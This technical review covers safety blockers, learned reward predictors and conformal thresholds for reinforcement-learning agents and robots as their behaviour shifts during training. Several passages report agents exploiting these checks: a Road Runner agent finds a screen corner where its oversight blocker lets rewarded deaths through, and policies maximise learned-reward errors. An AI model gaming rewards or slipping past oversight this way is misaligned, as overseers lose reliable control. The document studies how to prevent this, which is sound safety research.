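A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started. Suppose one early episode in 1,000 ends in a failure that the predictor wrongly scores as 1, and the predictor correctly scores every other episode as 0. The predictor's error rate is then 0.1% on early episodes. Under the optimal policy, which produces that failure more often, the error rate rises to about 13% at β = 0.2 and about 96% at β = 0.1.

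The outcome is very different if real successes score just as highly. Suppose 10% of the early episodes are real successes that also score 1. Training makes the successes and the misjudged failures more frequent by the same factor, so the failures can never exceed about 1% of episodes. The danger therefore depends on both how often the predictor is wrong and what else scores well. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the task as prediction with exponential weights, in which errors on high-scoring behaviour count for much more than they do in ordinary accuracy.

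Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a test that an engineer can run before training. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average of the episodes it can replace. In the drawer task, the starting policy's successes averaged 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. Both outcomes should therefore become more common and replace low-scoring failures, and both did. For the test, an engineer runs the starting policy, labels each episode by outcome and compares the average scores. This took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

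Another experiment applied the test to a robot that had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so the test only had to determine which position scored better. The prediction, made in advance, was that stacks of the wrong cube would increase in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The test was right in all nine training studies, including seven whose results were predicted beforehand. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with the learned reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's own record of task completion.

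This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from two simple tasks. Someone also had to name the relevant kind of failure in advance. The test uses only the starting policy's episodes, so it cannot evaluate failures that first appear during training.

*RENEW* (2026) describes a related problem with learned world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. A model trained on a fixed set of recordings is unreliable where the recordings are sparse. A policy that plans with the model will find and exploit its errors there, so those errors become common.

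### Human oversight in three Atari games

An early experiment produced one blocker that kept working and another that failed badly. Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a game without causing a single catastrophe. For about the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers oversaw a slowed-down game, and the agent received a penalty for attempting a catastrophic action. The blocker, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images), learned from the overseer's decisions and then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

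The researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's character, it was losing a life on the first level. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

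The blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker had learned from about 120 labelled catastrophes, all by one agent, but it also worked for agents with other network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. That last result shows that the blocker worked even against frequent attempts. It is weaker evidence about an agent that searches for the blocker's mistakes, because the earlier training took place in a modified game.

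Pong was also an easy case. The forbidden zone looks much the same however well the agent plays, and ordinary Pong gives no reward for entering it. The trained agent still tried to enter in about one episode in a hundred. This rate fell when the researchers switched off learning, and they concluded that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the penalty. So many of the later attempts were probably repeats of early ones, which the blocker had already learned to recognise.

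In Space Invaders, after the researchers had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. They estimated that collecting enough examples under those two would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen. The early data covered the later states because the researchers had noticed the gap and filled it.

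The first Road Runner blocker failed. Agents in this game can earn more points by dying at a particular moment, because they then repeat part of the first level instead of facing the harder second one. Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The researchers assumed the blocker failed because this position looked different from other positions.

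They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 early frames used to train the blocker, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

### Shift or label error in Road Runner

Label errors in the early data seem to have been necessary for most of the deaths in the Road Runner failure. The failure resembles distribution shift because a new behaviour defeated an old blocker. But the blocker was retrained without later data, and with no more examples from the top of the screen than before, and the death rate still fell by 95%.

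Distribution shift was probably necessary too. Apart from some brief spikes, the blocker with the mistaken labels had let few deaths through until the agent found the corner. Dying earned points, so the agent had a reason to keep going back there. Most of the deaths probably required both the label errors and the change in behaviour, so attributing a percentage of them to each would be misleading.

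The comparison also lacks a blocker retrained on the uncorrected labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the corrections. Retraining alone can change which unusual images a neural network gets wrong, and the next agent might then need much longer to find a new mistake. The 95% is therefore an upper estimate of the corrections' effect. The remaining rate of 0.0001 still means 100 deaths per million frames, and thin coverage may account for some of those.

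Label errors and thin coverage can also make each other worse. A few wrong labels have little effect in a zone with thousands of examples, but if a zone has only five and two are wrong, the classifier may learn to treat the whole zone as safe. After a miss, an engineer can look up the most similar early examples and check their labels. If some are wrong, correcting them is quick and may be enough. If there are no similar examples, the early data cannot fix the problem. It makes sense to check existing labels before paying for new ones, starting with the sparsest zones.

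### Preference labels from the start of training

An experiment by Christiano and colleagues, also from 2017, rules out label error as an explanation, because a program labeled each comparison between clips and always preferred the one with the higher true reward. Their reward predictor normally received new comparisons throughout training. In one variant, they collected comparisons only at the beginning and then trained the agent on the resulting predictor.

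The variant performed poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The predictor had learned part of the true reward, and the agent had maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues attributed the failure to the agent visiting different states as training went on. Early in training, a Pong agent loses many points and wins few, so early clips probably contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad and very little that winning one is good.

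The Pong blocker of Saunders and colleagues had also learned only from early play, and it kept working. This seems to be because it only had to recognise one position of the paddle, which a beginner reaches often, while the reward predictor had to value skilled play, which a beginner rarely produces. The agent was also trying to maximise the predictor's output, so any gap in the predictor affected what the agent learned. Christiano and colleagues ran this variant on several Atari games and simulated robots, with three to five runs of each, so the failure is unlikely to have come from one unlucky run. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

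### Learned rewards for robots since 2025

Recent reward predictors for robots start from much broader data, and some work well on policies that did not produce their training data. Liang and colleagues used two such predictors, without extra training for the task, to improve a real robot's policy. Success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes with their own predictor, Robometer, but only to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

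Each of these results comes from 20 test trials, so the percentages are rough. A predictor's record with one policy and task is also weak evidence of how it will do with another, even if its training data is broad, as Robometer's failure on the drawer task illustrates.

Wu and colleagues trained their success predictor on 1,600 simulated episodes from one robot policy, then used it to train a newer policy for 6,400 episodes, apparently without updating the predictor. Success rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across four groups of tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, it rose by 10.8 points, while training with Robometer lowered it by 13.8 points and training on only the success-or-failure result lowered it by 1.4. These runs used a single random seed, but they show that labels from one policy can be useful for training another. The predicted probabilities may have been wrong for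 the new policy, but a reward can still help if it ranks better situations above worse ones.

Another experiment tested whether updating the predictor helps. A real robot had to pick a carrot from a moving conveyor in one task and stack one shuttlecock on another in a second task. In the updated version, the predictor trained on 50 episodes from the starting policy, and the policy then trained on the predictor's scores. The improved policy produced another 50 episodes for a second round of both steps. In the fixed version, the predictor trained once on all 100 episodes before the policy trained. The updated version's final success rate was 8 to 12 percentage points higher.

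That comparison probably understates the problem with early data, because half of the fixed predictor's episodes came from the improved policy. If a state led to success 20% of the time under the starting policy and 60% under the improved one, a predictor trained on an equal mixture would estimate 40%, which is wrong for both policies. But the two versions also trained the policy on different schedules, which could explain some of the gap. And with 50 test trials per task, 8 to 12 points is a difference of four to six trials, about what chance could produce.

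## Collecting labels that cover later states

A predictor trained on an early policy can still be useful if it ranks situations correctly for a later one. This helps with collecting labels, because early controllers fail often and late ones rarely. Most recorded failures therefore come from versions no longer in use, but they can help locate the current version's failures. These records contain no labels for states that only a better controller reaches, so someone has to collect those labels as the controller improves.

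### What the failures of weaker controllers are good for

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for failures in a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. Both hardly ever failed. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three falls, far too few to train a classifier.

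Earlier versions of the same agents had failed much more often, and the training logs already contained those failures. For each episode, the researchers took the starting situation x (the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting pose), a description θ of the agent at that time, such as the training iteration, and whether the agent failed. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from x and θ. To find a failure of the final agent, they sampled many starting situations, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with fresh samples until the agent failed.

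| Median episodes needed to find one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Re-running situations that caused failures in training | none found this way | 10,000 |
| Learned predictor | 5 | 33 |

Relative to random testing, using the predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. These are medians across five separate agents, so they differ slightly from the ratios in the table. Including 70 minutes to train the predictor, finding a humanoid's fall took just over an hour, compared with about three days of random testing. Re-running old failures worked much less well, because an agent can learn to handle the exact situations it failed in and still fail in similar ones.

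Uesato and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which the probability of failure is a product:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

Here g(x) describes how hard the situation is, and h(θ) describes how prone the agent is to failing. If an early agent's h is 1,000 times as large as the final agent's, the same number of episodes yields about 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final agent's h remains poorly known, but this doesn't affect which situation has the highest predicted f, because an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same number.

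Suppose a novice driver crashes on 60% of wet bends and at 5% of junctions where the sun is in their eyes. If practice divides every risk by 30, the skilled driver's rates are 2% and about 0.2%, and wet bends are still the better place to look for crashes. But practice may help little against glare. If the skilled driver still crashes at 3% of those junctions, the ranking has reversed, and a search based on the novice's record would concentrate on the wrong situation. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the product never holds exactly, and that their approach is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

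Their predictor also had an easier task than most of the classifiers in the earlier sections. It assessed starting situations, and an agent's improvement doesn't change which tracks or poses a tester can start it from. A blocker or failure monitor has to assess states in the middle of an episode, which do change as the agent improves. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can still hold after a large fall in the failure rate, but weaker evidence about states that the early agents never reached.

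### Labelling the states the learner reaches

In imitation learning, the standard way to get labels for new states is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits. In early rounds, the expert may control some of the steps.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each recorded state.
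4. Add the newly labelled states to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that performs best in fresh runs.

If an imitator drifts onto the verge of a road, for example, the next round includes the expert's advice on steering back onto the road.

Saunders and colleagues suggested a counterpart for blockers, in which a person returns for further periods of oversight as the distribution of states starts to shift. Their experiments had only one period of oversight, so they did not test the idea. In the warehouse, a person might label 1,000 states from each of four checkpoints, and the blocker would retrain each time on all the labels so far.

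| Oversight period | Far-rack share of the new states | Far-rack labels so far | Far-rack share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 110 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 410 | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 910 | 23% |

The combined data still underrepresent the far racks, where the robot now spends half its time. But 910 examples are far better than ten, and the importance weight of a far-rack state falls from 50 to about 2.2, so a few states no longer dominate a weighted average.

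DAgger's theoretical guarantee does not carry over to this scheme, because the labels here train the blocker while reward trains the controller, whereas DAgger's labels train the policy. Each labeling period therefore covers the states the controller has already reached but not those it will reach after the next update. The Road Runner agent found its fatal corner after 16 million frames, so a second period held at 5 million frames would probably have missed it. It makes sense, then, to schedule oversight by how far the visited states have moved rather than at fixed intervals. DAgger also lets the learner make mistakes before anyone labels them, so a robot that could injure someone needs a person ready to stop it when it first enters a new zone.

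Labelling every state is tedious, so a supervisor may prefer to take control only when something goes wrong. HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant of DAgger, trains on the person's actions during these takeovers. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point out that HG-DAgger ignores the information in the person's decision to step in. The policy may therefore learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them.

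### What a dangerous example costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to collect a blocker's training data as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where t is the time a person takes over each observation, ρ is the number of observations per dangerous one, and N is the number of dangerous examples the blocker needs. For a new Pong agent, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ was around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock, or more than 330 eight-hour days.

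Dangerous examples are therefore quickest to collect early, but 120 of them from the loading dock may not help a blocker judge actions among the far racks. Suppose that, among the far racks, the early robot proposes a dangerous action on one step in 20 and the trained robot on one step in 2,000. The blocker needs 120 dangerous examples from that zone, and each observation takes 0.8 seconds.

| How the examples are collected | Observations per dangerous example | Time for 120 examples |
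|---|---|---|
| Early robot, person watches everything | 2,000 | 53 hours |
| Trained robot, person watches everything | 4,000 | 107 hours |
| Trained robot, person watches only the far racks | 2,000 | 53 hours |
| Early robot, started among the far racks | 20 | 32 minutes |

The method that takes the least effort is to put a clumsy controller into the states that a skilled one reaches. In simulation, an engineer can save states from the new checkpoint and start an old checkpoint from them. The labels should describe the action itself ("this would knock over the rack"), because how the old checkpoint's episode ends may be a poor guide to how the new one's would. This method can't fully replace data from the trained robot. An early robot might drop boxes because its grip is poor. After training, it might clip a rack because it drives faster, and only the trained robot's own runs would show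 that danger.

Exploration can also broaden the early data before anyone labels them. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for learning a reward from preferences, the agent first spends 10,000 steps without a task, earning a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. A teacher then starts comparing clips of its behaviour. This initial exploration made learning faster and improved the final result for a simulated four-legged robot. However, an agent looking for unfamiliar states won't necessarily find those that take skill to reach, and on a real robot the search could be dangerous.

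### Choosing when to ask a person

A person's labelling time is better spent on states that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Saunders and colleagues proposed, but did not test, using novelty to identify these states, so that the person could rest while the agent was in familiar states and return when it approached new ones. They estimated that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, watching an agent until it had reached every room with a dangerous ledge would take at least a year. Novelty has the advantage of not depending on the classifier's own judgement, but it can't reveal errors in familiar states, such as those caused by mistaken labels.

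Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The models' predictions tend to differ where the data don't determine the answer. Lee and colleagues chose which pairs of clips to show the teacher at random, by disagreement among three reward models, or by how close the predicted preference was to 50/50. The last two methods did better than random choice for the four-legged robot, but not on two simpler walking tasks. The teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the true reward, so these comparisons didn't include the effects of fatigue or inconsistent answers.

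Ju and colleagues give an example from 2026 in which disagreement coincided with an error. They trained five safety critics for a legged robot on flat ground, then tested them on uneven ground with stronger pushes. In one illustrative run, a version that relied on an idealised model of the robot predicted a sharp drop in safety that didn't happen, and disagreement among the critics peaked at about the same time. A single run doesn't show how often disagreement accompanies errors. Disagreement can also stay low when the critics are wrong, because they share their training data. If the few relevant examples have the wrong label, all five critics may learn the same mistake.

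A third option is to ask for labels on the states with the highest predicted risk. The search by Uesato and colleagues shows how efficient this can be when the ranking is good. The prediction may come too late for a person to step in, though. When Ju and colleagues pushed their robot on flat ground, their critic gave an average warning of about 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, before a failure. The overseer in Pong needed 0.8 seconds for a single observation. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some settings the system could block any action that seems to lead to an unfamiliar state and have a person judge it later.

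The more serious problem with selecting states by predicted risk is that the person never sees a dangerous state that the classifier confidently rates as safe. The person therefore also has to label some states that the classifier rates as safe. If the classifier is wrong about one in 200 of these, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, while a sample of 1,000 has a less than 1% chance.

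Uesato and colleagues derived a rule for dividing tests between situations that look risky and those that look safe, when the aim is to estimate the overall failure rate. Their estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where p is the probability of a situation in normal use, q is its probability under the tester's selection, and c is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is an importance weight that corrects for testing some situations more often than they occur. The estimate is most precise when q is proportional to p√f, where f is the true probability of failure. In practice, the learned predictor stands in for f.

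The square root keeps the tester from focusing too much on the obvious risks. Suppose 1% of situations have a 25% chance of failure, and the rest have a one in 10,000 chance. Selecting in proportion to pf would put 96% of tests in the risky situations, while the square-root rule puts 34% there and the rest in situations that look safe. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. In driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000.

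The signals can also be combined. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a predictor that compares each situation with similar ones in its training data and raises the predicted risk when there are none. An unfamiliar situation then gets tested even if nothing like it has caused a failure before.

### Which old data to keep

After several rounds of collection, the stored data come from many versions of the controller, and the engineer has to decide how much of the older data to use. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a model to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, and gave the agent this prediction as an extra input. Training the model only on the current policy's episodes would leave much of the state space uncovered, while training it on all past episodes would include many outcomes from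 policies that behave quite differently. They therefore stored past episodes in a fixed-size buffer, which discards the oldest ones when it is full.

In their tests, a model trained on this mixture of recent policies helped the agent more than one trained only on the current policy's episodes. They suggest this is because the mixture covers more states and the model's predictions fluctuate less from one policy update to the next. They measured how well the agent learned, not how accurate the predictions were. The comparison also doesn't show how large the buffer should be, or whether discarding old episodes is better than keeping them all.

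Ju and colleagues were more worried about forgetting. They keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe buffer, so the critic keeps training on failures even when they become rare. Their experiments tested the whole system, so they don't show how much the two buffers contributed.

This mixture also stops the critic's scores from matching the real frequency of failure. Suppose 1% of states in use are unsafe. A critic trained on batches that are 80% unsafe might give a state a 50% risk when the risk, corrected for the different mixture, is about 0.25%. The scores can still rank states correctly, but an engineer who needs probabilities or a threshold has to adjust the scores using data with the natural mixture.

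The arguments for using a buffer of recent data and for keeping old failures assume different kinds of labels. A label that records how an episode ended can go out of date as the controller improves, which favors a recent buffer. If the label is a person's judgement that an action is unacceptable under all circumstances, there is little reason to discard it.

How close a state was to the failure also matters for labels based on outcomes. A robot one step from hitting the ground will probably fall under any policy, while the outcome from 25 steps away depends much more on what the policy does next. Ju and colleagues give less weight to unsafe examples further from the failure because they consider those labels less reliable. They multiply the weight by 0.95 for each step, so an example five steps before a fall counts 77% as much as one at the fall, and one 25 steps before would count 28% as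 much. For the same reason, it may make sense to keep the last moments of old failures for a long time and discard the earlier parts sooner, although neither paper tested this.

When the labels come from a model, an engineer can recompute them instead of discarding the data. In *PEBBLE*, the agent learns from stored steps, each with a reward from a learned reward model. When new preferences change the model, the stored rewards no longer match it, so Lee and colleagues recompute all of them after each update. This greatly improved learning for the four-legged robot and took no extra human time. Recomputing removes inconsistencies between old and new labels, but not errors that the updated model still makes.

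A blocker's human labels shouldn't be overwritten in this way, but running the retrained blocker on the labeled frames can show which labels to check. Saunders and colleagues found mistaken labels partly by looking for frames where the blocker disagreed with the human label. Reviewing a few hundred disagreements takes far less time than reviewing all 20,000 frames.

### Labels that exist only where someone stepped in

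Once a controller is mostly reliable, the only human labels may come from the moments when a supervisor stopped it. Treating every other step as safe can mislabel dangerous ones, since nobody may have been watching, the supervisor may not have noticed the danger, or the consequences may have come later.

Pronovost and colleagues analysed how much such records can teach a controller that learns to avoid being stopped. They write φ(s,a) for the probability that the supervisor stops action a in state s, and define a policy's average rate of stops as

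$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[\phi(s,a)\big],$$

where d is the policy's visitation distribution over states and actions. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from a single best policy, only that policy's visitation distribution brings the rate to zero. If the supervisor stops only one particular blunder, a huge range of policies does so, including useless ones. In a simulated moon-landing task, the supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. One that also stayed close to its original policy learned to land.

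The absence of a stop is weak evidence that an action was safe. Pronovost and colleagues note that an action may never be stopped and still lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable. For example, a car that enters a bend too fast might not be stopped until it starts to skid. If every unstopped step is labeled safe, the classifier learns to treat the fast approach as safe. Spreading labels backwards from the stop to earlier steps, as a safety critic does, avoids some of this problem.

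Late reactions cause a similar error, because the stop is recorded at a later state than the one that prompted it. When Pronovost and colleagues delayed the stops in simulation, the method that relied on stops alone got worse, while the one that also used the original policy still performed well. Their supervisors were programs, so the experiments don't measure how often real people miss dangers or react late.

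Supervisors may also notice more dangerous actions in some zones than in others. Suppose a warehouse supervisor stops 90% of dangerous actions in the aisles but only 30% among the far racks, where the view is poor. A classifier that fits these records perfectly would predict a 30% chance that the supervisor stops a dangerous action among the far racks, so with a threshold of 50% it would let the action through. More records from the same supervisor would only make the 30% estimate more precise.

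The bias was probably smaller in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, because their overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Where that is impractical, the log should at least record when someone was watching, and a person should later review a random sample of the steps that nobody stopped. Suppose the supervisor stopped 0.4% of far-rack steps, and a reviewer finds that five out of 500 unstopped steps there should have been stopped. The missed steps are about another 1%, so the supervisor caught fewer than a third of the dangerous actions. The classifier most needs examples like the reviewer's five corrections, because its existing labels mark such actions as safe.

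## Checking that a safety threshold still holds when the controller is updated

A classifier with better labels still needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen for one version of a controller may be wrong for the next. If an engineer picks a threshold that catches 90% of failures in test runs of the current checkpoint, it is not guaranteed to catch 90% after the controller changes. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, but its proof relies on an assumption that an update violates.

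### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Let a run's score be the highest value that a failure monitor outputs during the run, so that the alarm goes off if the score exceeds the threshold. To limit false alarms, the engineer scores n successful held-out runs and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score.

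This works if the 99 runs and the next successful run are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the 100 runs could have occurred is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10%. The argument doesn't depend on how good the monitor is. A useless monitor would also raise false alarms on 10% of successful runs, but it would miss most failures.

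The engineer can limit misses in the same way. With 99 failed runs, the engineer can take the 10th lowest score as the threshold, and a new failure will score below it at most 10% of the time. The limits on misses and false alarms may conflict. If keeping misses to 10% needs a threshold of 0.4 or lower, and keeping false alarms to 10% needs 0.6 or higher, no threshold meets both limits, and the engineer has to improve the monitor.

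Failed runs are also harder to collect. A controller that fails on 1% of runs needs about 9,900 runs to produce 99 failures. Setting any threshold at the 10% level requires at least nine failures, which take about 900 runs.

The 10% is an average over all the batches of held-out runs the engineer might have collected. With 99 runs, the true rate for one batch typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points.

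### What an update breaks

Independent runs of one fixed controller, from the same range of starting conditions, are exchangeable. If 99 runs come from the old controller and the next comes from a new one, the 100 runs are not exchangeable, because the last differs systematically from the others. Suppose the old controller's failures were mostly violent crashes, and a threshold of 0.4 caught 90% of the failures. If the new controller fails less violently, and half of its failures never score above 0.4, the monitor misses that half.

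The simplest remedy is to freeze the new checkpoint, run it under supervision and recalibrate the threshold, so that the held-out runs and later runs come from the same controller. This works well for a monitor that only raises an alarm, as long as the controller stays fixed and it is practical to collect the supervised runs.

Recalibrating a blocker is circular because changing its threshold also changes which states come next, so the runs used to set the threshold no longer represent what happens under it. Supervised runs may also be too dangerous or slow to repeat at every update. Operators can keep adjusting thresholds in service, but that corrects errors only after they happen. The other options are to reweight the old data, widen the safety margin, or limit how far the new controller can depart from the old one.

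### Reweighting the old data

Importance weighting starts from a simple identity. Write $d^{\text{old}}$ and $d^{\text{new}}$ for the two controllers' visitation distributions, and e(s) for the classifier's error in state s. Multiplying and dividing by the old distribution gives

$$\sum_s d^{\text{new}}(s)\,e(s) \;=\; \sum_s d^{\text{old}}(s)\,\underbrace{\frac{d^{\text{new}}(s)}{d^{\text{old}}(s)}}_{w(s)}\,e(s).$$

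The left side is the average error over the new controller's visits. The right side is an average over the old controller's visits, with each state weighted by w(s). We can therefore estimate the new error rate from old labels, provided that the old controller sometimes visited every state the new one visits.

In the warehouse example, the weights for 1,000 early labels are as follows.

| Zone | Early labels | Weight of each | Total weight |
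|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 900 | 0.22 | 200 |
| Aisles | 90 | 3.33 | 300 |
| Far racks | 10 | 50 | 500 |

Half of the total weight rests on the ten far-rack labels, which is why all 1,000 are worth only about 38 from the trained robot. That figure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000}{26.04} \approx 38.$$

The far racks contribute 25 of the 26.04 in the denominator. An engineer would need about 26,000 early labels to match 1,000 labels from the trained robot.

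Weights can also correct a conformal threshold, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019. The engineer adds up the scores' weights until they reach a share 1 − α of the total, instead of counting scores up to position k. The total includes the weight of the next state, whose score is still unknown and is therefore treated as the highest. For a far-rack state in the warehouse, that weight is 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%, so if the engineer wants at most 4% of scores to exceed the threshold, no finite value has the guarantee.

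Estimating the weights requires running the trained robot to learn that it spends half its time among the far racks. Nobody has to label those runs, so reweighting mainly saves labeling. The weights are easy to estimate with three zones, but with camera images the engineer needs another learned model, whose errors can invalidate the guarantee.

Reweighting states also leaves concept shift uncorrected, as with the crash labels for the wet bend.

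### Widening the margin

Another approach adds enough margin to the threshold to cover anything the update might change. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain it with a self-driving car and a pedestrian. A fixed predictor gives the pedestrian's expected path. A run's score is the greatest distance, at any moment, between the pedestrian's expected and actual positions. The threshold is the radius r of a tube around the expected path, and the car plans to stay outside it. The radius is valid if the pedestrian leaves the tube in at most a share α of runs.

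The pedestrian reacts to the car, which makes the problem circular. A smaller radius allows the car to pass closer, the pedestrian then steps further aside, and the earlier runs no longer justify the radius. The method therefore works in rounds:

1. Start with a radius large enough to be safe under the first policy.
2. Run the current policy $\pi_j$ several times and compute $q_j$, a high quantile of the scores.
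3. Choose the next policy and radius together, so that the radius covers $q_j$ plus the most that the change of policy could add.
4. Run the new policy and repeat.

The condition in step 3 is

$$r_{j+1} \;\ge\; q_j + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert_\infty.$$

The last factor is the largest change in the car's command at any step. The constant $\beta_T$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can move over a task of T steps per unit of that change.

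### How many runs the quantile needs

The quantile $q_j$ is stricter than in ordinary conformal prediction because the guarantee applies to the particular batch of runs that the engineer collected. With probability at least 1 − δ, the batch gives a radius that at least 1 − α of new runs respect. To achieve this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace α with

$$\bar{\alpha} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

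For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the values they used, the required percentile depends on the number of runs.

| Held-out runs | Adjusted level $\bar{\alpha}$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 0 | none |
| 150 | 0.0001 | highest score |
| 200 | 0.013 | 98.7th percentile |
| 500 | 0.045 | 95.5th percentile |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 93.9th percentile |

This formula gives no valid threshold with fewer than 150 runs, and lowering the target from 10% to 1% would require about 15,000 runs at every update. The formula is convenient but requires more runs than necessary. If the runs are independent, setting the threshold at the highest of 29 scores gives the same guarantee at the 10% level, because the probability that all 29 fall below the true 90th percentile is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. For a 1% target, the highest of 299 scores is enough. This exact calculation is better when few runs are available, although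 taking the highest score makes the threshold sensitive to a single unusual run.

### How far behaviour can change

The proof finds $\beta_T$ in two stages. It limits how far the car's path moves when its commands change, and then how far the pedestrian's path moves in response:

$$A_T = L_{Xu}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Xx}^{\,t}, \qquad \beta_T = \left(L_{Yx}A_T + L_{Yu}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{Yy}^{\,t}.$$

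Each L is a sensitivity. For example, $L_{Yx}$ is the most that the pedestrian's next state (Y) can change per unit change in the car's current state (x). $L_{Xx}$ and $L_{Yy}$ describe how much of an existing deviation remains one step later. The symbol u stands for the car's command.

For example, let $L_{Xu}$ and $L_{Yx}$ both be 0.1, let $L_{Yu}$ be 0, and let the car and the pedestrian have the same carry-over factor.

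| Share of a deviation left after one step | $\beta_T$ over 50 steps | $\beta_T$ over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 438 | 68,000 |

The length of the task hardly matters if deviations fade, but if they grow by 5% per step, changing a command by 0.001 over a 100-step task requires an extra margin of 68 metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far too conservative even for moderately long tasks. They suggest running policies for a range of radii and using the steepest response to estimate the constant instead. This adds to the probability that the guarantee fails, and the steepest response may occur between the tested radii.

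### Choosing the next radius

The next radius depends on the next policy, which depends on the next radius. A search can solve this by trying different radii and planning a route for each. There is also a formula if the car's commands change by at most $L_U$ for each metre of radius. With κ = $\beta_T L_U$, changing the radius by one metre can move the pedestrian by at most κ metres. If κ < 1, the smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

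$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the runs show that 1 metre is enough, and κ = 0.3. The next radius is 1.23 metres, and the extra 23 centimetres allow for how the pedestrian might react to the new plan. If the current radius is 1 metre and the runs show that 2 metres are needed, the next radius is 2.43 metres.

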